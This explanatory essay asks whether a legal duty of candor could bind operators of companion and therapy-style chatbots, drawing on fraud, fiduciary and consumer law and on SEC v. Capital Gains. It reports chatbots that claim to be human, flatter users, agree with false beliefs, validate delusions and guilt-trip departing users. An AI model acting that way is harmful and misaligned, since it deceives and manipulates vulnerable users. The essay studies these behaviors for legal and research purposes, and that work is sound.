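# Could a legal duty of candor apply to emotionally engaging chatbots?

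## What a duty of candor is and which chatbots it might cover

A duty of candor is a legal duty to tell another person the material facts, including unwelcome ones, and not to mislead them. A fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important to the decision. American law has placed the duty, in varying strength, on trustees, company directors, investment advisers and doctors, all of whom hold knowledge or power that the people relying on them lack. People now rely on chatbots in some similar ways, using them as friends, partners and informal therapists. Many of the underlying models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Whether the law could require companies to make their chatbots truthful depends first on what "truthful" means, since the word covers at least four separate requirements.

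### Four demands

At its most modest, a duty of candor would forbid a chatbot to misrepresent what it is, for instance by claiming to be human or a licensed therapist. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) recounts the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had had cognitive deficits since a stroke. In March 2025 he set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The chatbot had repeatedly told him that "she" was real and had given him an address in New York. He fell while trying to catch the train and died three days later. A rule about identity would have covered those messages. It would change less for most users, because people typically know that a chatbot is not a person and become attached to it anyway, as *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) points out.

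A rule against knowingly making false statements goes further and is the core of fraud law. It does not cover someone who sincerely but carelessly repeats a falsehood.

Negligent misrepresentation is a false statement made without reasonable care, on which someone justifiably relies and suffers a loss as a result. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied that rule to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page linked from the reply ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on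 the answer. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada had lied or had even known what the chatbot wrote. The decision does not bind American courts, and a fare difference is a much easier loss to prove than a decline in someone's health.

Volunteering material facts that the other person has not asked for is candor in the strict legal sense, and here the ordinary American rule runs the other way. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, a bank sold a man a house with termites and did not mention them. The highest court of Massachusetts rejected his claim under the "rule of nonliability for bare nondisclosure". Silence counts as fraud only where the silent party had a duty to speak, which Utah's Supreme Court, in *First Sec. Bank v. Banberry Development*, traced to trust, confidence, unequal knowledge or other circumstances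 of the dealing. For a fuller list, courts turn to section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. As *Negligent Nondisclosure* sets out, a duty to disclose may exist in five situations:

- a partial or ambiguous statement would mislead without more;
- an earlier statement would now mislead;
- one party knows that the other is mistaken about a basic fact;
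- the parties have a fiduciary relationship or one of trust and confidence;
- a speaker learns that someone is about to rely on a false statement that the speaker never meant as a ground for action.

Half-truths are on that list, so an operator might have a duty to correct one even without a special relationship with the user. But section 551 concerns business transactions, and a user's decision about her own health is hard to classify as one.

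Legal writers disagree about whether candor is a separate duty. Open Casebook's *Duty of Candor*, a teaching text on corporate law, treats it as part of the duties of loyalty or care. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) lists it with loyalty, care and good faith as one of four duties that AI developers owe their users, but accepts that other divisions are possible. If candor is only a part of what fiduciaries owe, a company that is not a fiduciary does not owe it. Lange also uses "candor" more narrowly than everyday speech does, to cover facts about the service itself, such as a model update, a revised persona or a change to the chatbot's memory. Lange places flattery that keeps users engaged under loyalty instead.

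A company can break one of these rules while keeping the others. Air Canada took too little care, though nobody showed that it had lied. A stockbroker who has no relationship of trust with a customer need not volunteer every material fact but must use due care in giving any advice, according to an opinion in *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner and Smith Inc. v. Boeck*. A person can also breach a duty of candor without causing any provable loss. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery stings with finding of breach of the fiduciary duty of candor* (2025) describes a June 2025 ruling in which Delaware's business court found that a fund manager had not been forthright with an investment partner, and awarded one dollar. A companion chatbot could open every session with a notice that it is software, never say anything its maker knows to be false, and still leave out the fact its user most needs.

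### Companion, therapy-adjacent and general-purpose chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that a company builds, or a person uses, to sustain a personal relationship. Specialized products include Replika, Nomi and Character.AI. According to Fraser and colleagues, the makers of these products adapt a language model to keep up a steady persona, express affection and remember personal details, and some of the chatbots also send messages unprompted. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini handle writing, searching and many other tasks. A therapy-adjacent chatbot is one that people use for mental health support but that is not a licensed or approved treatment.

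About one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support, according to a February 2026 survey in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). The survey also found that 4% of adults use them for companionship and 20% for medical advice. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that RAND Corporation researchers surveyed 1,009 teenagers and young adults in November 2025. Of those aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and most had told nobody, according to The Washington Times (2026).

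Other surveys report much larger numbers, mainly because they measure something else. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of adults had used a companion app at least once, while 8% called themselves frequent users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported that 27% of adult internet users have social and emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its definition includes people who talk through a problem at work as well as those in a simulated romance. Companies' own totals are larger still (Browning gives Replika more than 40 million users and Character.AI more than 25 million), but they do not show how many people rely on the product. Pew's 4% and 10% are the safer guide to how many adults would say they use a chatbot for company or comfort.

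The categories overlap because one product can belong to all of them in the same week. The young people in the RAND survey had turned to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI as well as Character.AI when distressed. In the Elon survey, 31% of those who used AI socially or emotionally considered their chatbot a friend, and 67% had used it for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle. People often start with a practical task and only later embrace the relationship, Fraser and colleagues write, and general-purpose chatbots encourage this by writing in the first person. A law that covered only products marketed as companions would therefore miss much of this reliance. If coverage instead depended on how each person used the product, a company would have trouble telling which customers the law protected.

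### Who would owe the duty, and what they can know

The duty would fall on the operator, the company that offers a chatbot to the public and controls how it behaves. A chatbot owns nothing, cannot appear in court and does not choose its own design. When Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, the Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) likewise says that software is not a legal agent just because it looks and acts like one. Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still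 dispute causation and foreseeability, and may offer evidence that someone else was partly at fault. Such evidence matters when one company trains a model and another builds a companion app on it. Lange would divide the duties between them according to what each controls.

Knowledge is harder to attribute to a chatbot. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, describe language models as "incidental truth tellers". A model predicts likely strings of text, so its true statements result from probability and human feedback rather than from any intention to tell the truth. If that is right, "lying" is the wrong word, because a liar contradicts their own belief. Wachter and colleagues prefer "careless speech", and propose a legal duty for model providers to reduce it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues against seeing AI agents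 as machines that merely follow their programming, because they can already withhold information strategically and behave sycophantically.

Researchers have developed working definitions of a model's "belief". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) put science questions to a model with no context and recorded the answers as its "true belief". It then repeated the questions in the name of a user who claimed expertise and favored a particular answer, and looked for cases where the model switched to please that user. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) examined the internal workings of twelve models whose parameters anyone can download. In each, many of the same components signaled that a statement was wrong, whether the model was judging the statement alone or responding to a user who believed it. When Pandey silenced those components in one small model, its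 rate of agreement with users' errors rose from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the models detect the error and agree anyway. Pandey uses "lying" only for the measurable signal and makes no claim about conscious knowledge or intent.

A court can avoid that puzzle by asking what the company knew. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes that a corporation has actual knowledge of a fact once it has run a procedure that confirms it, and *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that courts have been cautious about attributing agency to AI, and looks for intent in the designer. These are scholars' proposals rather than holdings, and they leave a gap, because an operator may know from internal tests that its model often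 endorses false beliefs without anyone at the company knowing that a particular reply to a particular user was false. Knowing about the tendency therefore better supports a claim that the company was careless, or that it hid the tendency, than a claim that it deliberately lied.

### Three legal routes

A fiduciary is someone legally bound to put another person's interests first because that person has entrusted them with power or judgment. Trustees and agents are fiduciaries because of their roles. In other cases, a court examines the facts to see whether one party placed confidence in the other, who gained influence as a result. LSU Law's *Fiduciary Duty* quotes a 1910 Illinois decision holding that such a relation may even be "merely personal". A fiduciary owes care, disclosure and loyalty, which means not letting its own interests override those of the person it serves. The duty of candor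 is most firmly established in fiduciary relationships, but a chatbot user would have difficulty showing that one exists, since courts ordinarily treat a company and its customers as strangers bargaining at arm's length.

Professional duties start with a license and a patient or client. A doctor who takes on a patient must show reasonable competence and obtain informed consent, which is the patient's agreement to treatment after hearing the material risks and alternatives. Daniel Solove, a law professor writing on TeachPrivacy, notes that doctors and therapists have training, licenses and established legal responsibilities, and that AI currently has none of these. A chatbot's operator does not take on a doctor's duties just because a conversation resembles therapy. Licensing law can still apply to someone who practices without the required license, or who presents themselves to the public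 as qualified or licensed, which is called holding out.

Consumer protection law applies to businesses that deal with consumers, whether or not they hold a license or a position of trust. It forbids deception, meaning statements, omissions or practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer regulator, can act against a company without proving that it meant to deceive, and state attorneys general enforce similar statutes. Some of those statutes also let individuals sue, which is called a private right of action. Because omissions count, a company can break the law by staying silent, but chiefly when its silence gives buyers a false impression of what they are buying. The law does not create a general duty to tell consumers unwelcome truths about their own lives.

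### The medication example

Suppose a woman pays for a companion app. She tells the chatbot that she has stopped taking her bipolar medication and feels wonderful, and she asks whether she was right to stop. The chatbot warmly agrees. The operator advertises the app as "always on your side", and its own tests show that the model agrees more with users who are emotional.

The reply is dangerous even though nobody claimed that the chatbot was human or licensed. Stopping such medication can bring on a relapse, and feeling wonderful can be an early sign of mania. The chatbot did not tell her this, although her question called for it. She also did not learn about the test results, and she could hardly have asked about tests she did not know existed. The slogan might be an undertaking to serve her interests, or it might be ordinary advertising. It is also unclear whether she will come to harm,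 which affects the choice of legal route because a negligence claim requires an injury or a loss, while a regulator can bring a deception case without one.

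## Experiments on warmth, flattery and accuracy in chatbots

In the medication example, the operator's own tests showed that its model agreed more with emotional users. Researchers have found much the same thing. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how making a chatbot friendlier affects its accuracy, and how agreeable chatbots affect their users. They mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages below describe those older models, not the products on sale at the end of 2026. The methods matter more for the law because a regulator could apply them to any model.

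### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made a warmer copy of each of five language models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies with more empathy and validation, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies (fine-tuning). Finally, they asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

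The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions did worse on all four tasks, by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

The gap between the warm and original models was 6.8 points on questions with no added line about the user's feelings or beliefs. It widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 12.1 points when the user stated a false belief along with an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down thinks that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Happiness, anger and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference on their own. The woman in the medication example feels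 wonderful, so the sadness result does not apply to her, but the result for emotion combined with a false belief comes close to her case.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself caused the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a curt, neutral style. The error rates of these "cold" versions ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. An operator that ran only those tests before a launch would have missed the increase in errors.

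Other ways of making a model warm may not have this effect. When the researchers instructed three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. Large companies may also use more elaborate training than this study did. On the other hand, the researchers trained the models on ordinary conversations, while a companion app may use far more intimate material.

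### Why training on approval rewards agreement

The Oxford researchers did not reward the models for pleasing people. The most likely explanation is that warmth and avoiding contradiction often go together in human writing, and the models learned both. Commercial chatbots can also become sycophantic through their users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company takes a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the reply is correct and safe and whether users like it.

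A simplified example with invented numbers shows how training can come to favor agreement over accuracy. Suppose each reply's score is *c* × correctness + *a* × approval, where the developer chooses the weights *c* and *a*. A user states a mistaken belief. A reply that corrects it gets 1 for correctness but only 0.4 for approval, because many people dislike correction. A reply that agrees gets 0 for correctness and 0.9 for approval. If both weights are 1, the correction scores 1.4 and the agreement 0.9. If the developer triples the weight on approval, the correction scores 2.2 and the agreement 2.7, so training will make agreement more common, even if the developer never wanted the chatbot to say anything false.

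In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher than that of replies that disagreed with them.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

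The fuller account, published on May 2, is unusually useful evidence of what a company knew. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the launch process included no test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it although some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over such problems even when it cannot measure them perfectly. State governments now argue that this kind of agreeableness is itself deceptive.

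Sycophantic errors, unlike ordinary factual errors, depend on what the user has suggested. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will tend to give that date to everyone, and better data may fix the error. A sycophantic model gives the right date to a neutral questioner but the wrong one to a user who has already suggested it. More knowledge will not fix this, because the model may already have the right answer, as Pandey's experiments suggest. If agreeable replies bring people back, these errors also benefit the company, at least in the short run. Sycophancy therefore looks more like the conflict of interest that a duty of loyalty addresses than a lapse of care.

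### What agreeable replies do to users

Cheng and colleagues measured how common sycophancy was by giving 11,587 prompts to eleven models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and counting how often each endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. About 2,000 of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote, and the models sided with those writers 51% of the time. In one case that The Decoder quotes, GPT-4o told someone who had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins that their intention to clean up was "commendable".

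The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

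Some participants read that the reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. The AI label lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its influence on them, which is a bad sign for laws that rely on reminding users that a chatbot is not human. Tone did not affect their judgment, and a friendly reply that disagreed with the user worked as well as a neutral one that disagreed. Together with the Oxford results, this suggests that a kind manner does little harm in itself, and that harm arises when training for kindness also changes the substance of the answer.

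These experiments measured people's intentions shortly after one exchange, not their later behavior. They also compared supportive replies with critical ones, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. The researchers considered using neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. This matters for a duty of candor because an accurate but noncommittal answer may mislead, as a half-truth does, if the user takes it as a yes.

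### Replies to users who say goodbye

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six such apps responded when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers sorted the apps' replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.ai at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

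An experiment with 1,161 adults tested whether the tactics worked. Each participant chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Plea not to abandon a companion that exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |
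| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Mention of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. Of 250 participants who kept writing, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. The tactics also carry a commercial risk, since in a later experiment they made people more likely to say they would quit the app.

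A rule against false statements would cover only some of these messages. A chatbot that claims to need the user makes a false statement about itself. But when a chatbot says it has "one more thing" to say, it may well go on to say it, and that message held people longest. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. The law of deceptive or unfair practices may cover it, but a duty of truthfulness alone probably does not.

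### Therapy-style chatbots and clinical standards

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, compared chatbots' replies with the guidance human therapists follow. They wrote two messages for each of five symptoms (suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania and obsessive-compulsive behavior) and a yes-or-no question about the reply to each message. In one message, the user believed they were dead, and a suitable reply had to tell them they were alive. None of the language models told them this. Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, replied that the user seemed to have "difficult feelings after passing away".

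GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Commercial therapy chatbots scored about 50%, though each answered only ten messages. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model handled delusions properly about 45% of the time, but the language models almost always responded well to signs of mania. The mania result is some evidence that a real chatbot might do better than the one in the medication example, but it rests on only two messages. The researchers had also given the models a summary of good clinical practice, which raised their scores considerably, and an app that promises to be "always on your side" presumably gives its model different instructions.

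Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, evaluated models by professional judgment instead of against fixed answers. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counselors held 110 practice sessions with models they had instructed to use cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking treatment. Three licensed psychologists reviewed another 27 simulated sessions. The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation but did not measure how often each occurred. One was over-validation, as when a client said she felt that her father wished she had never been born and the model sympathized without questioning the belief. The practitioners also saw the opposite fault, in which models lectured clients, imposed solutions or suggested that clients had caused their own problems. A law that simply rewarded contradicting users could make this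 second fault worse.

The list also includes "deceptive empathy", which covers phrases such as "I understand". The argument is that software has no self that could understand anything, so the phrase must be false. If the law adopted that view, nearly every warm sentence from a chatbot would be a violation. Consumer law's test of deception is narrower, and many users would say they know they are talking to software.

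### Benefits to users and ways to reduce sycophancy

Companion chatbots also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness, largely because users felt heard. Moore and colleagues oppose using language models as therapists, but they cite a survey of people with diagnosed mental health conditions in which almost half had used a language model for support. More than half of those users found it helpful, and 9% received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. In another survey, some Replika users said the chatbot had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts.

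The most rigorous evidence is a four-week randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on mental health dialogues. Its users improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians read every message so they could correct bad advice. The results support using a supervised chatbot with selected patients, which differs greatly from offering a companion app that anyone can download.

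Warmth and accuracy can also coexist. Cheng and colleagues wrote friendly replies that disagreed with the user, and Flourish offers emotional support without trying to keep people who want to leave. Some remedies are easy to apply. OpenAI reported that it removed much of the harm from the GPT-4o update by changing the model's instructions, before it had restored the old version. Moore and colleagues found that adding clinical guidance to the instructions improved the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of skilled therapists who disagree kindly, but leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities. An operator that knows of a simple precaution and does not take it will find it harder to argue that it used reasonable care.

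### What a legal standard could measure

A workable legal standard needs a test that different examiners would score alike and a threshold that a company can know in advance. Agreement with false beliefs comes closest to meeting both conditions. An examiner can ask questions with settled answers in a neutral form, then ask them again with a mistaken belief attached and perhaps a sentence about the user's mood. The second error rate minus the first measures sycophancy separately from ignorance, because a model that does not know an answer will tend to get it wrong both times. A statute could cap that difference or require operators to publish it. A general duty to test for accuracy would achieve much less, because the warm models in the Oxford study passed the standard tests.

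Manipulative replies to a user's goodbye can also be measured. The two people who sorted the replies for De Freitas and colleagues agreed almost completely, with scores between 0.91 and 1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Both were co-authors applying their own categories, so a regulator would want outsiders to repeat the sorting.

Personal advice is harder to judge because it often has no settled answer. Cheng and colleagues had to use the votes of Reddit readers as their standard. They got similar results with paid online participants, but a court might reasonably ask why either group should define good advice. Clinical questions are somewhat easier. When Moore and colleagues turned each one into a yes-or-no check, the raters' agreement score was 0.96, but they warn against treating their ten messages as a benchmark because therapy "is not a multiple choice test". Other projects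 try to cover more of professional ethics. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) grades a model's ethical reasoning from 1 to 5 on each of five principles of the American Psychological Association, including integrity, and *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) builds test scenarios from Chinese counseling codes. Such grades can be used to rank models, but a company whose model scored 3 for integrity could not tell from that score which replies had broken the law.

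Volunteering unwelcome facts is the part of candor these tests measure least well, because someone has to decide beforehand which fact the chatbot should mention. Clinicians could decide this for a user who has stopped taking bipolar medication, but it is hard to see who could decide it for a user who asks whether to forgive her sister.

All of these tests measure rates, which are more useful to a regulator than to an injured user, who has to prove how one particular reply harmed her. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose behavioral audits before a model is released. These audits would need to be repeated often, because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

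## Investment advisers: the case of SEC v. Capital Gains

If people keep using a chatbot because it agrees with them, its operator has a financial reason to leave their mistakes uncorrected. Investment advisers can also profit from advice that does not suit their clients, and federal law requires them to disclose such conflicts of interest. The leading case is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963), in which the U.S. Supreme Court treated an adviser's failure to disclose a conflict as fraud, although nobody had shown that the advice was bad.

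### A newsletter that traded on its own advice

Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, the firm bought shares shortly before recommending them in the report as a long-term investment. Each time, the price rose within a few days and the firm sold at a profit. It did not tell its subscribers about these trades, which are known as scalping.

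The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, sought an injunction ordering the firm to disclose such trades in future. It relied on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit upon any client or prospective client". The trial court refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to injure its clients or that they had lost money. An appeals court agreed by five votes to four. Cox (1962), the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, wrote to the SEC's chairman that he would take the case there "against my better judgment" if the agency insisted.

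The Supreme Court ruled for the SEC, with one dissent. Justice Arthur Goldberg's opinion started from the history of the Act. Before Congress passed it, the SEC had studied the advisory business, and both advisers and SEC staff had warned that an adviser's financial interests could subconsciously bias the advice. Goldberg concluded that Congress wanted to "eliminate, or at least to expose" every conflict that might bias an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously". Requiring proof of intent to injure would have defeated that purpose, since an adviser with an unconscious bias intends no harm.

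Goldberg also thought the lower courts had defined fraud too narrowly. Intent and injury are essential when one stranger sues another for damages, but courts had long required less of a claimant who sued a fiduciary, or who sought an order preventing future harm instead of money. A fiduciary owed clients "utmost good faith, and full and fair disclosure of all material facts". The order would require the firm to disclose only its dealings in the shares it recommended, just before and after each recommendation, not everything it owned.

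The firm replied that it had honestly believed in its advice, but Goldberg thought this was irrelevant. An adviser who plans to sell within days profits from a brief jump in the price, while a client who holds the shares for years needs the company to do well. Clients were entitled to know about the adviser's short-term interest when they judged the advice.

This reasoning fits sycophancy well. A regulator would have to show that the operator gains when the model agrees with users, and that users do not know this. It would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted to mislead them, or what the model "believed". Capital Gains advertised its service as "devoted exclusively" to protecting and growing its subscribers' money, and Goldberg noted that the firm intended subscribers to rely on that claim. The companion app in the medication example similarly promises to be "always on your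 side".

### What advisers must disclose now

The SEC's current reading of the duty, set out in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), has two parts. Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must disclose all material facts about the advisory relationship and either remove its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and fairly. Under the duty of care, the adviser must learn enough about the client's finances and goals to give advice in the client's best interest. It must also investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information.

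A disclosure has to be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. An adviser cannot write that it "may" have a conflict when it already has one. In the *Robare Group* case, the SEC found a firm's disclosure inadequate because the firm wrote that it might receive a certain kind of payment when it already had an arrangement to receive it. By the same standard, a notice that a chatbot "may make mistakes" would be inadequate if the operator already knew from its tests when the chatbot makes them and whom they favor.

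Disclosure, followed by the client's informed consent, prevents a conflict from being a violation in itself. The consent need not be written. A client can give it by staying with the adviser after a proper disclosure, and the adviser need not check that each client understood. But disclosure has three important limits:

- The advice must still be in the client's best interest. A client who knows that her adviser earns a commission has not agreed to a bad investment.
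- Some conflicts are too complex to explain to an ordinary client. The adviser must then remove the conflict, or reduce it until an explanation is possible. It also cannot rely on consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand.
- The client cannot waive the duty as a whole. A contract can limit the service to a single financial plan, for example, but it cannot declare that the adviser is not a fiduciary or that the client accepts all conflicts.

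Brokers, who carry out trades for customers, work under a different standard. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in June 2019, applies when a broker recommends a security or investment strategy to a retail customer, whereas an adviser's duty covers the whole relationship. An adviser who manages a portfolio for an annual fee must therefore keep monitoring it, while a broker generally has no duty to monitor an account in which the customer makes the decisions.

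A legislature writing rules for chatbots would face a similar choice. It could attach duties to each piece of advice, which would suit a general-purpose chatbot that answers one question about a drug. Or it could attach them to the relationship, which would suit a companion chatbot that talks to the same person every evening and might detect over several weeks that she is becoming unwell. The second approach would require much more monitoring of private conversations.

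### A conflict in numbers

Suppose a client has $100,000 to invest and her adviser is choosing between two funds that hold the same shares. Fund A charges 0.1% a year and pays the adviser nothing. Fund B charges 0.6% and passes 0.25% on to the adviser, which is $250 in the first year. If the shares return 6% a year before charges, she will have about $177,400 after ten years in Fund A or $169,200 in Fund B.

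The adviser must tell her about the payment, for example by saying "we receive $250 a year if you choose Fund B and nothing if you choose Fund A". That deals with the conflict, but it does not justify recommending Fund B, because she would pay about $8,200 and get nothing extra in return. The SEC lets advisers recommend a more expensive investment when other features outweigh the cost, but Fund B has none.

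Suppose a companion app charges $15 a month. Each month, 6% of subscribers cancel if the model corrects their mistakes, and 5% cancel if it tends to agree with them. These figures are also invented. The average subscription lasts one divided by the cancellation rate, or about 17 months in the first case and 20 in the second, so each subscriber brings in $250 with the model that corrects them and $300 with the agreeable one. Across a million subscribers, the company earns an extra $50 million from the agreeable model.

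An app that sells advertising has a different incentive, because it earns more when people use it longer. If each minute of conversation brings in two cents and the agreeable model keeps people talking for five more minutes a day, the operator gains $36.50 per user per year. A subscription app earns nothing directly from those minutes and has to pay for the computing. Its revenue depends on renewals, which longer conversations may or may not encourage.

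The adviser can find its conflict of interest by reading its contract with Fund B, but a chatbot operator would have to measure its own, for instance by comparing how many users renew under two versions of the model. The experiments by Cheng, De Freitas and their colleagues don't show what that comparison would find, because they recorded whether people said they would come back or quit, not whether they renewed.

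If the operator found such a conflict, full and fair disclosure might read: "Our model agrees with emotional users more often, even when they are wrong, and users stay subscribed longer when it agrees with them." Some people would choose another app after reading that. The disclosure would probably do little for the woman in the medication example, just as the AI label did little to protect the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The SEC's approach to conflicts that clients cannot properly understand would help her more because it would require the operator to change the model.

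### Personalized advice and publications

The Act defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, directly or through publications. But it excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". Christopher Lowe, who had a criminal record, published investment newsletters although an SEC order barred him from working with advisers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered his newsletters, so the SEC could not stop him from publishing them. Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalized advice, and it was wary of licensing the press. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that commenting on specific securities did not by itself give a publication "the personalized character that identifies a professional investment adviser", according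 to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission (1985)*. Three justices thought Stevens had misread the statute.

The Capital Gains report was also impersonal, since all 5,000 subscribers received the same text. *Lowe* does not necessarily protect such a newsletter, because a bona fide publication must also be disinterested, as the National Law Review explains. A publisher that secretly trades on its own recommendations would have trouble meeting that condition.

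Courts have since applied the exclusion to websites that users can customize. Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha* describes a 2024 ruling on an investment site that grades thousands of securities and lets subscribers filter and compare them. The federal court in New York found no personalized advice, despite what an analysis on Mondaq (2024) calls "surface-level customization". The site let subscribers choose what to look at but did not work out what each of them should do.

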